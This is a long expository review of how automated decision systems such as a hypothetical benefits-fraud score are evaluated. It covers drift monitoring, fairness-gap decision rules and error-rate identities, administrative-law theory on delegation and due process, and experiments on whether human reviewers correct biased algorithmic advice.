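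It is possible to prove that concept drift is invisible when P(X) stays the same. Before outcomes arrive, a monitoring program has only the features and whatever it can calculate from them, including the model's scores and how confident they look. Features and outcomes together follow

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

and the monitor's data depend only on P(X). Suppose 10,000 claimants have irregular incomes. Last year 10% of them were committing fraud, and this year 2% are, because irregular work has become common among honest people and fraudsters have found other methods. If the recorded incomes and other features have the same distribution in both years, so do the scores. Any rule for raising an alarm will then go off exactly as often this year as it would have if nothing had changed. A better monitor cannot help, because the information it would need is not in the data.

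Real concept drift often leaves a trace in the features. A new kind of fraud may come with unusual rents or addresses, for example. But people who commit fraud have a reason to avoid leaving such traces, so drift that leaves no trace matters most in fraud detection, which is what the benefits office bought its system to do.

### A score for the strength of the evidence

Solozobov proposes a way to track how the evidence about a system weakens during the blind period. The score S runs from 0 to 1 and describes the evidence, so a low value means that nobody can be sure how well the system works, even if it happens to be working well:

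S = A(w_C·C + w_F·F + w_R·R + w_P·P)

- C is completeness, the share of recent decisions with a confirmed outcome.
- F is freshness, which shrinks as the latest confirmed outcomes get older. Solozobov sets it to e^(−0.02t) after t days, so it halves about every 35 days.
- R is reliability, measured here by the model's F1 score, a standard measure that is high only if the model catches most fraud and most of its flags are right.
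- P is representativeness, or how closely current cases resemble those on which somebody tested the model.
- The four w's are weights that add up to 1. For fraud detection Solozobov chose 0.2 for completeness, 0.3 for freshness, 0.3 for reliability and 0.2 for representativeness.
- A is a gate. It equals 1 while completeness and reliability are above set minimums and falls towards 0 when either drops below its minimum, so that fresh and representative data cannot make up for missing outcomes or a poor model.

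The paper tests the score on a public set of 590,540 online card transactions from 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A simple model learned from the first 30 days, and Solozobov followed it through five later periods of 30 days. At day 60, with no drift added, completeness was 0.760, freshness 0.301, reliability 0.182 and representativeness 0.555. The minimums were 0.6 for completeness and 0.15 for reliability, so the gate stayed at 1:

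S = 1 × (0.2 × 0.760 + 0.3 × 0.301 + 0.3 × 0.182 + 0.2 × 0.555) ≈ 0.408

Solozobov counts anything below 0.5 as insufficient evidence. The standard minimum for reliability in Solozobov's fraud settings is 0.7, but the paper lowers it to 0.15 because such a simple model could never reach 0.7. With the standard minimum, the gate would be 0.26 and S about 0.11. The choice of constants can therefore change the result almost fourfold on the same evidence.

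Solozobov then added artificial drift and tested whether a monitor without access to outcomes could detect it. The monitor tracked the features, the model's scores and the model's uncertainty. It detected covariate drift in all five periods, and mixed drift, in which both the features and their relation to fraud changed. It did not detect concept drift in any period. By the last period the true value of S had fallen to 0.008, while the monitor's estimate was 0.294, the same as with no drift.

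That last result was certain in advance. Solozobov imitated concept drift by relabelling a growing share of the fraudulent transactions as legitimate and leaving the features alone, so the monitor received exactly the same data as before. The experiment therefore illustrates the proof but does not test it. The relabelling also cut the recorded fraud rate to 0.2%, which mixed concept drift with prior probability shift. The perfect detection of the other kinds of drift slightly overstates how well the monitor would work in practice. Solozobov counted drift as detected when the monitor's estimate fell at least 0.05 below its value for the same period without drift, and a real office has no drift-free version of the month for comparison.

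A separate simulation shows how fast the evidence decays if no new outcomes arrive. It starts from values measured in the first 30 days of the transaction data and applies assumed decay rates. At day 60, S was 0.418 without drift and 0.242 under concept drift. Even without drift, S fell below 0.5 after about 32 days.

These results come from one data set in one field, and Solozobov says the weights and thresholds need recalibrating elsewhere. The order of the results is more believable than the exact numbers, since any reasonable score would fall as outcomes age, and faster if the model is also failing. At the same decay rate, freshness in the benefits office would be below 0.01 by the time the first investigation closed. That rate may be far too fast for housing benefit, where fraud presumably changes more slowly than in online shopping, but nobody has measured it.

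### When a fairness gap justifies action

Small samples also make comparisons between groups uncertain. The benefits office wrongly flags 8.2% of honest claimants born abroad and 3.1% of the others, but it would not know these figures without investigating everyone. Suppose it checks 50 honest claimants from each group and finds four wrong flags among those born abroad and two among the others. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 13, so the true error rates might be equal, or even lower for those born abroad. With 500 from each group and 41 and 16 wrong flags, the gap is 5 points and the interval runs from about 2 to 8. The gaps are similar, but only the larger sample gives the office much reason to change the score.

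Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, turn this reasoning into a decision rule. They call the strength of the case for acting "statistical actionability". Besides the size of the gap, the rule takes into account the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the interval around it, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. It also depends on the setting, including how much harm a delay would do and how costly a correction would be. It gives one of four recommendations:

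- Correct the system, if the gap is probably large and the evidence is precise and plentiful.
- Collect more data, if the gap could be important but the group is too small or the estimate too uncertain.
- Keep monitoring, if there are signs of a problem that do not yet justify a correction or a special effort to collect data.
- Do nothing for now, if the evidence points to no meaningful gap.

Fan and Wang tested the rule in simulations, where they knew which gaps were real. A simpler rule based only on the size of the gap raised a false alarm in 37% of the cases where no action was warranted and missed 16% of real bias. Their rule cut these figures to about 4% and 5%. The average loss from the decisions, which counts missed bias more heavily than false alarms, fell by only 19%, presumably because collecting data and monitoring add to the loss as well.

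They also applied it to 38 audits of standard fairness data sets. The simple rule recommended a correction in 32 of them. Of those 32, the new rule recommended a correction in eight, more data in 20 and monitoring in four. Nobody knows which of the 38 systems needed correcting, so the comparison shows how much the advice changes but not whether the new advice is better.

A rule that requires evidence before action is hardest on small groups, because evidence about them accumulates slowly. In the simulations where real bias was very rare, a version of the rule calibrated under other conditions waited too long, and its decisions led to losses about 54% higher than the best possible decisions would have. Fan and Wang suggest pooling data from several sources, deliberately sampling more of the smaller group, or acting as a precaution when waiting would do too much harm.

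Deciding to collect more data also means deciding to leave the system running in the meantime, unless someone switches it off. Another year of data collection would mean another 1,600 wrongful flags for honest claimants born abroad. The office can use statistics to estimate how likely it is to be wrong about the gap, but deciding how many wrongful flags to accept while it finds out is a moral and legal matter. So is choosing which gap to measure, since fairness measures can conflict.

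### Ways to shorten the wait

One objection to the rule of three is that it ignores what assessors already know. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to include this knowledge. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible error rate, which hardly anyone can justify. The conservative version needs only one or two statements, such as "I am 80% sure that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000", and assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with them.

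By their theorem, an assessor with that 80% belief needs about 1,730 error-free cases to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The rule of three requires 3,000, although its 95% is how often a worse system would fail the test, not the probability that this system is good. With a 90% belief, the theorem's number falls to about 830. With a 50% belief, it rises to about 3,270, so a weak belief does not help. Zhao and colleagues were writing about self-driving cars, where a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify by other means may justify a strong belief, but a fraud score learned from investigators' hunches has nothing comparable to support one.

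Researchers are still developing the method. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. Such work is some evidence that assessment methods are advancing, but these papers concern safety-critical software such as reactor protection systems and vehicles. The methods would need good evidence about benefit decisions before they could shorten tests of the systems that make them.

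Better sampling is a more practical remedy for the benefits office. If a small group has at least 3,000 members, the office can sample 3,000 of them directly instead of drawing a random sample of 150,000. It can also reserve some investigators to resolve a small random sample quickly. If 1% of decisions are wrong, 300 random cases have a 95% chance of including at least one error. A monthly sample of that size would therefore soon reveal a serious case of concept drift that feature monitoring could not find. Solozobov suggests checking outcomes more often than every 30 days, though only as a hypothesis to test in other fields. The drawback of sampling is that 98% of the claimants picked would be honest people facing an investigation for no particular reason.

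Proxies, meaning indirect signs of error, are easier to collect. Solozobov lists complaints, how often staff overrule the system, disagreement between two models, and outcomes that arrive early. Some of these can reveal concept drift because they contain a little information about outcomes. They can also mislead. Complaints may fall because letters no longer explain how to complain, and early outcomes tend to come from easy cases. Accuracy estimates based on a model's own confidence are usually too high under concept drift, because that confidence stays high even though the rules the model learned no longer hold.

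Developers can also release a system in stages. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can establish how safe a car is, but large-scale use is hard to justify until its safety is known. It proposes combining testing before release with careful engineering, feedback from use and a strong safety culture. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more mathematical version of staged release called confidence bootstrapping. Developers tie each stage to a conservative estimate of the chance of completing it without a failure, so exposure starts small and grows with the record of safe operation.

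Suppose a clinic releases an AI system in stages to prescribe acne medication without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the physicians find no errors among the first 100 cases, the rule of three bounds the error rate at about 3%. At that rate, a dozen of the next 400 patients could still get wrong prescriptions, and they are treated before a physician reviews the decision. Five hundred cases without errors would lower the bound to about 0.6%. But a group that makes up 2% of patients would account for only about ten of those 500, and ten cases without errors bound the group's error rate at roughly 26%.

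These risks may be acceptable for acne creams from a short list, and the early stages would probably catch a seriously faulty system. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for a system that suspends housing payments. The bounds also assume that the physicians recognise every error. Their approval is an expert opinion given immediately, while a bad reaction or an ineffective treatment may take weeks to appear. After the 500th patient, evidence will accumulate only as fast as physicians check it. At 20 prescriptions a week, the clinic would need almost three years to reach 3,000 cases, and if it replaced the model during that time, it would have to restart much of the counting.

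## Legal and ethical theory: what delegation changes and why a principle does not settle a test

Evaluators must decide what an error is before they can count a system's errors. The clinic's physicians can decide this for acne prescriptions, but whether a housing payment was wrongly suspended depends partly on the law. Several legal scholars argue that automation changes who interprets the law and who gets a chance to object.

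### How delegation moves the decision

Suppose the regulations let the hypothetical benefits office suspend payments to anyone who fails "without good reason" to report a change in income. The argument that delegation matters then runs as follows:

1. Someone has to interpret "good reason", because no regulation can list every reason a person might have.
2. An official interprets the phrase with a particular claimant in view. The official writes down why two weeks in hospital did or did not count, and an appeal tribunal can question those reasons.
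3. A system needs an interpretation before the claimant turns up. Its designers supply one when they choose the data, the target (the outcome that the model learns to predict) and the threshold.
4. Their choices apply to every claimant, but they seldom write reasons that a tribunal could examine.
5. Appeals examine decisions about individuals, so they tend to miss the stage at which the designers made the important choices.

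In the benefits office, the data have no field for a stay in hospital. The model's target is whether an investigator recorded fraud, which is not quite the test in the regulation. The manager set the threshold to suit the investigation team's capacity, so the size of the team determines how much suspicion it takes to open a file. The people who made these choices were interpreting the regulation, perhaps without noticing.

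Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) gave the argument an influential legal form. Under US administrative law, an agency that makes a general rule usually has to publish a draft and let the public comment, while an agency that decides one person's case must give that person notice and an opportunity to be heard. Citron argues that automated systems combine making rules and deciding cases without the safeguards of either, because programmers change rules as they translate them into code.

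Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004. Its programmers altered more than 900 rules, and the system issued hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations about Medicaid, food stamps and welfare. Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

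Citron uses an imagined claimant to show why such errors are hard to contest. A 60-year-old woman loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps, but the system does not classify her that way. Perhaps the caseworker misunderstood the stay with her sister, or the code wrongly excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. The real software also asked whether a claimant was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy required, and her answer to that question may have affected the result. She should get a hearing if the facts were wrong, and the public should have had a chance to comment if the programmers had in effect made a new rule. She cannot tell which happened, because the system keeps no record of the facts and rules behind each step (an audit trail).

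Colorado's troubles are evidence of careless translation of law into code as much as of delegation. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which looks back at such benefit systems, notes that programmers embedded wrong rules more often through mistake or inattention than on purpose. A well-tested age limit leaves a programmer almost nothing to interpret. The argument about delegation is stronger when the law is vaguer, and it is strongest for a machine-learned score, because nobody wrote down an interpretation that a lawyer could compare with the regulation.

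### Discretion, reasons, appeals and blame

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because someone has to judge afterwards whether the speed was reasonable in the circumstances. According to Citron, software applies only rules, so an agency that automates a standard has replaced it with a rule. That was a fair description of software in 2008, but a language model can now read a claimant's letter about a hospital stay and assess whether it meets a "good reason" standard. This restores some flexibility, but the agency's instructions and the model's tendencies still affect every case at once, and the explanation the model generates may not reflect how it produced its answer.

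Automation can also change the policy itself. US law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. Citron points out that a programmer may be tempted to encode the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Agencies may even avoid policies that are hard to encode. According to a legal-services worker whom Citron cites, technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been expensive to automate.

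An official with the discretion to excuse a hospital stay can also choose to excuse only the people he likes. Citron accepts that automation is preferable where consistency matters more than flexibility, or where human prejudice is a greater danger than automation bias. Citron would keep a person in charge where, under a law, an official "may" act, or where the law's terms require someone to weigh conflicting aims.

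A claimant who does not know the reason for a decision has little to argue about at a hearing, and the hearing officer may presume that the computer is right. An expert could examine the code, but courts are unlikely to order that. To decide how much procedure the government owes a person, courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the person's interest, the errors that extra procedure would prevent, and the cost to the government.

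Citron objects that a court applying the test to one appeal counts the whole cost of finding an error but only that claimant's share of the benefit. Suppose an expert charges $60,000 and finds a coding error that wrongly took $600 from each of 1,600 claimants. In one claimant's appeal, the government would be spending $60,000 to correct a loss of $600. Across all the claimants, the same work would correct losses of $960,000, and nobody would have to pay for it again. This matters less with human decision-makers, because extra procedure has to be paid for in every case. Claimants can sometimes sue together, which lets the court count more of the benefit, but first they have to discover that they share a problem.

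Delegation may also change who gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, adds that this protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

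The caseworker with forty flagged files has about 12 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. If a newspaper reports that a claimant's benefits were suspended because an insurance payout was treated as undeclared income, the caseworker's name will be on the suspension. The manager who set the threshold and the vendor who chose the training data had more influence on the outcome, but neither signed anything. Human oversight can therefore give an organisation a person to hold responsible even when it catches no errors.

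We can't tell from a few famous accidents how often blame falls this way. Some operators also deserve the blame, such as a caseworker who had an hour, saw the insurance letter and suspended the payment anyway. An auditor can use a log of reviews to check, at least in part, whether a reviewer had enough time, information and authority to change the outcome.

### How far existing administrative law can cope

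Some lawyers think administrative law needs little change, since officials have long relied on machines. An officer who issues a fine on the evidence of a speed camera must show that the camera was properly tested, but need not explain the physics of radar. US judges also defer to agencies on technical matters. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court held that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its own field. In *State Farm*, decided the same month, it required agencies to explain their choices and consider alternatives. On this view, an agency could lawfully use a score that nobody can explain in detail if it explains the score's purpose and data and shows that the score works.

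Defenders of this position add that much of administrative law exists to restrain officials. A 2011 study of one US Social Security office found that some of its busiest judges granted fewer than 10% of disability claims and others more than 90%. A claimant there might reasonably prefer a fixed threshold. Courts have dealt with hidden rules before. Citron cites a 1988 case in which a federal appeals court found computer-generated notices inadequate because they did not tell claimants that they had violated an agency rule of thumb.

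This reply deals well with the complaint that automation removes discretion, since much discretion is worth removing. It also addresses the idea that an unexplained formula is unlawful in itself. It is weaker when applied to an individual claimant. Good average performance is a reason to use a score, but it does not explain why the office suspended one person's rent. Some claimants also want a person to hear them out even if the result would be the same, and a test based on errors and costs does not take that into account.

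Another weakness of the speed camera comparison is that a technician can check a camera against a known speed in an afternoon, while the benefits office has no such quick reference for its score. If the office validates the score against investigators' earlier decisions, it learns only how well the score reproduces their hunches.

British courts face a more basic shortage of information. *The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) reports that the UK government has used at least 55 automated systems, and argues that neither Parliament nor the courts are well placed to scrutinise them. Vendors may keep code confidential, programmers may be unable to explain a result, and people often learn that a system affected them only after something has gone wrong. The paper proposes mandatory impact assessments before deployment, and algorithm audits as part of the duty of candour,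 which requires a public body to give the court the relevant facts when someone challenges its decision. Both proposals build on existing legal mechanisms, which fits the view that the doctrines are mostly adequate, provided that judges get evidence to apply them to.

The US constitutional right to due process binds governments but not banks or employers, which leaves a separate gap for private decisions. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, want the due process tradition to inform safeguards for scoring more widely. Under their proposal, regulators could test scores for fairness and accuracy, and individuals would get a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on them. A regulator's test could catch errors that no individual appeal reveals, but the regulator would first have to decide what a fair score is.

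### Why a principle does not choose the measure

Everyone in the benefits office may agree that its score must be fair, but the designers still need a measure of fairness to calculate, and several reasonable measures conflict.

The base rate, p, is the share of claimants in a group who are committing fraud. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of fraudsters the score misses, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of honest claimants it flags. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flags that are correct.

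As a share of the whole group, the correct flags are p × (1 − FNR) and the wrong ones are (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017 in a paper on scores that predict reoffending. It means that if two groups have different base rates and the score has the same PPV and FNR for both, their false-positive rates must differ. Take two groups of 3,000 claimants, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each:

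| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 30% | 10% |
| Claimants committing fraud | 900 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 630 | 210 |
| Wrong flags | 420 | 140 |
| Honest claimants | 2,100 | 2,700 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5.2% |

The vendor can truthfully call the score even-handed because, in both groups, a flag means a 60% chance of fraud and the score catches 70% of the fraud. An honest member of group A can also truthfully object that he is almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest member of group B. The score also fails the four-fifths rule, because 65% of group A and 88% of group B avoid a flag, an impact ratio of about 0.74.

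Equalising the false-positive rates means giving up something else. If the office lowers group A's rate to 5.2% by issuing fewer flags there, and keeps the share of flags that are correct (the PPV) at 60%, it will catch only 18% of that group's fraud. If it still wants to catch 70%, it needs a more accurate score for group A, and 85% of flags in that group will then be correct, compared with 60% in group B. Raising group B's rate to 20% would also equalise the rates, but only 28% of the flags in that group would then be correct.

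If the score catches any fraud, the conflict disappears only when the base rates are equal or every flag is correct. Human investigators face the same conflict, so it is not an argument against delegation, although an automated system makes the conflict easier to measure.

An office can also wrongly use the identity to excuse unequal false-positive rates. In the benefits office, claimants born abroad and other claimants have the same base rate and false-negative rate. Their false-positive rates of 8.2% and 3.1% differ because only 11% of the flags on claimants born abroad are correct, compared with 25% for the others. A better score could close that gap without violating the identity. Even when base rates seem to differ, they may come from records of whom investigators used to suspect, so an office that cites the identity should have to show where its base rates came from.

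More data would improve the estimates in the table but would not show which rates ought to be equal. That depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Unequal false-positive rates may be tolerable if a flag leads to a friendly phone call, but the risk to honest claimants deserves much more weight if a flag stops the money they use for rent.

### Who has the authority to choose

Laws often leave such choices open deliberately. Kroll and colleagues explain that vague wording lets legislators pass a bill despite disagreeing on details, leaves room for unforeseen circumstances, and allows different approaches to be tried. Courts then settle the meaning case by case. Software needs an answer on the day it goes live, so the programmer will choose one if nobody else does.

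Kroll and colleagues think legislators should avoid leaving policy choices to programmers, because a programmer's choice affects everyone at once, voters cannot hold the programmer to account, and programmers are unlikely to be experts in the policy. They suggest that agencies publish guidance for developers, and that software have an expiry date so that someone has to reconsider it. For the benefits office, the legislature or the agency would decide in public how to weigh missed fraud against wrongful flags, and give its reasons. The vendor would report which combinations of the two error rates are achievable.

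The timing of the choice can matter legally as well. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city. It accepted that an employer may consider, while designing a test, how to give people of every race a fair opportunity, but objected to throwing out the results afterwards. Kroll and colleagues conclude that building non-discrimination into an algorithm from the start is safer than relying on audits to find a disparity later.

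That reading is plausible, but *Ricci* was about an exam that candidates had already taken. Retraining a hiring score for future applicants is arguably different from cancelling results that people have earned. If courts treated the two alike, an employer that measured its system's effects could face more legal risk than one that did not.

### From principle to evidence

Turning a principle such as accountability into something an outsider can check requires many choices. In the table, "threshold" means the pass mark for the control, not the cut-off for a fraud flag.

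| Step | Example in the benefits office | Who should choose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | The office answers for its decisions | Legislature |
| Requirement | A claimant whose payment stops gets a prompt appeal to a second official who can restore it | Legislature, or the agency after public comment |
| Measure | Share of appeals decided within 14 days | Agency, after consulting claimants |
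| Threshold | At least 95% in each quarter | Agency, with published reasons |
| Control | If there is no decision by day 14, the software restores the payment automatically | Agency, with the vendor building it |
| Evidence | Times of appeals, decisions and payments, checked against bank records | Outside auditor, who picks the sample |

Other people could start from the same principle and measure something else, such as the share of letters that give the real reason for a suspension. That would also measure accountability, and an office could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

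The control in the table makes the office bear the cost of its own delays, but the office will also pay some fraudsters for longer. An auditor could test the control by lodging trial appeals, leaving them undecided and seeing whether the payments resume. If the auditor also drew 300 real appeals at random and found that all were decided on time, the rule of three would put the share decided late below about 1%.

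None of this would show that the decisions were right, because the office could score 100% by rejecting every appeal on day 13. To check the decisions, independent officials would have to decide a sample of appeals again without seeing the first result. The office could also score well if only 40 people a year appealed because the letter did not explain how. The auditor therefore needs the number of suspensions as well as the number of appeals, and a way to ask people why they did not appeal.

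### How to prove that a system followed its rule

Citron wants vendors to publish their source code and agencies to test systems on hypothetical cases written by independent policy experts, before launch and after each change in policy. Kroll and colleagues have doubts about publication. Tax cheats could study the code of an audit system, and the code of a machine-learning system shows how it learns but not the rule it has learned. Publishing a rule also does not prove that the agency used it. Citron's test cases avoid most of these problems because the testers need only the system's answers.

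As an alternative, Kroll and colleagues propose two tools from cryptography. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The standard teaching example has two millionaires at lunch who want to find out which of them is richer, and so should pay, without disclosing their wealth. In the benefits office, the method could work like this:

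1. Before scoring anyone, the office computes a commitment to its model and threshold. The result is a short string of data, together with a secret opening key. The office publishes the string in a dated official journal.
2. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the office cannot feasibly find a different model that would match it.
3. For each claimant, the office publishes further commitments to the data it used and the result it reached.
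4. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model and threshold, applied to the committed data, give the committed result.
5. If a claimant sues, the court can order the office to open the commitments and check that the contents match.

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 green cards a year. The results first reported for 2012 were wrong because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants suspect that the government picks the winners, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who think the visa shows they secretly work for the United States. Even if the code were published, nobody could rerun the draw and get the same winners, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system.

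The proposed lottery starts from a recorded random number, or seed, which the State Department cannot control alone. The seed might combine a number drawn at a public ceremony with one that the department committed to beforehand. Anyone could then verify the draw without seeing the applications. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to prove the department added no fake entrants.

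These tools suit a lottery unusually well, because following the declared rule is most of what makes a lottery fair. With a fraud score, however, each of the office's 4,000 wrongful flags could come with a valid proof, because the office did apply the same model and threshold to everyone. Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity and are clear that it does not make a policy good. The proof also does not establish that the data are true. If a clerk recorded the insurance payout as undeclared income, the office can still prove that it applied the model correctly to the incorrect record.

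Besides consistency, the tools can in principle verify any property that a second program can check, such as whether a score would stay the same if the claimant's recorded sex were different. A score can pass that check and still rely on features closely related to sex, such as gaps in employment. Error rates are harder to verify because they depend on knowing the right answer in each case. The office could prove that it had calculated the 8.2% correctly from its investigators' findings, but not that the findings were right.

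Kroll and colleagues also concede that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and designers have to build them in from the start. The methods would be useful to the benefits office for exposing secret exceptions for favoured claimants and unannounced changes to the model or threshold. An assessor could also use commitments to check which version of the score was used in each decision.

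### What principles can do without a test

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known case against relying on principles in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI and noted that their lists resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Medicine has had some success with principles, but Mittelstadt argues that it has four supports that AI development lacks:

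- common aims, and a legal or moral duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history with established norms
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- strong legal and professional accountability.

The vendor's programmers illustrate Mittelstadt's point. They owe their duties to an employer whose customer is the benefits office, so the claimant is not their client. They need no licence, so none can be revoked. Mittelstadt also warns that agreement on broad principles can conceal deep political disagreement. The two groups in the fairness example could both sign a statement that scores must be fair, but they would disagree about whether the actual scores met that standard.

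Mittelstadt's comparison describes 2019, and some of the gaps have narrowed since. The EU's AI Act creates legal duties for high-risk systems, although most of them have yet to take effect. Kroll and colleagues' proposals address his third gap for procedural regularity but offer much less for contested ideas such as fairness. Mittelstadt's argument also concerns principles on their own, so it leaves open how useful they are when combined with law.

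Defenders of principles point out that no set of rules covers every case. A designer who takes accountability seriously may add a field for hospital stays even though no regulation mentions one. Experiments would be needed to find out whether reading a code of ethics makes designers more likely to do this. Principles can also rule out some measures before anyone collects data. For example, overall accuracy cannot be the test of fairness at the benefits office, because a high average can hide many errors about a small group.

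Principles can also make later rules legitimate. An EU expert group published seven principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the Act's preamble refers to them. In an older example, the US Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without due process but does not define the term. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that due process requires a hearing before the government cuts off welfare. Six years later, in *Mathews*, it held that due process did not require such a hearing before the government stopped disability benefits.

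The principle did not determine the procedure in either case, but it gave claimants an argument that a court had to answer and that could force an agency to change. A company's published AI principles usually give a rejected applicant no comparable argument, even if they are much more detailed.

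## Experiments: whether human review and ethics codes change decisions

Many laws on automated decisions assume that a person overseeing a system will catch its errors. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that rely on this assumption and found little evidence for it. According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably protect others against an algorithm's errors, biases or inflexibility. Policies that expect them to do so can give agencies a false sense of security about adopting an algorithm and make vendors and policymakers less accountable when it fails. The reviewer is then left to take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

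The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, on the assumption that it reduces risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The EU has postponed this duty along with the others for high-risk systems.

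*TechDispatch 2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A log showing that a caseworker opened every file would not establish such an impact. That requires comparing the office's decisions with those it would have made without the caseworker, and experiments are the most direct way to do this.

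### Fair and discriminatory advice in Italy and Germany

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for doing a job. The applicants also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much of it to repay.

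The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from about 92% to 85% for lending and from 91% to 85% for hiring.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, knowing that the performance of one chosen applicant would determine the payment. Of the professionals, 460 decided without advice, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

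The professionals followed both kinds of model equally, but not very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but those who received it earned no more than those who didn't.

Without advice, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair models removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The generic models, which gave men much better grades and Germans somewhat better ones, led to discrimination against women and Italians. The advice influenced each choice only weakly, but enough to reverse the average gender bias. A plain warning about discrimination did not prevent this.

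In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

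### Biased recommendations for matched résumés

Reviewers followed the machine's recommendations much more closely in a US experiment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring choices by 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates for an interview. Four candidates were qualified, with résumés matched for quality. Two of these were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified.

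Participants first chose without advice and then saw simulated AI recommendations. Some recommendations favoured neither group. Others favoured one group moderately, at rates based on tests of real language models, or included only candidates from that group. The researchers excluded choices that included the unqualified candidate, so every remaining choice contained both qualified candidates from one group and one from the other.

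The second column below gives the estimated share of choices that included both white candidates for high-status jobs such as construction manager. The other columns are calculated from it. For example, if both white candidates are chosen 90.4% of the time and only one is chosen otherwise, each has an average chance of being chosen of (1 + 0.904)/2, or about 95%.

| AI recommendations | Both white candidates chosen | Chance for each white candidate | Chance for each non-white candidate | Impact ratio |
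| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.3% | 75% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Equal | 48.8% | 74% | 76% | 0.98 |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75.0% | 88% | 63% | 0.71 |
| Only white candidates | 90.4% | 95% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25.0% | 63% | 88% | 0.71 |
| Only non-white candidates | 9.3% | 55% | 95% | 0.57 |

Participants' choices passed the four-fifths rule without AI but failed it when the AI's recommendations were even moderately biased. In most conditions, participants favoured white candidates at about the same rate as the AI did. They resisted a little when the AI recommended only one group.

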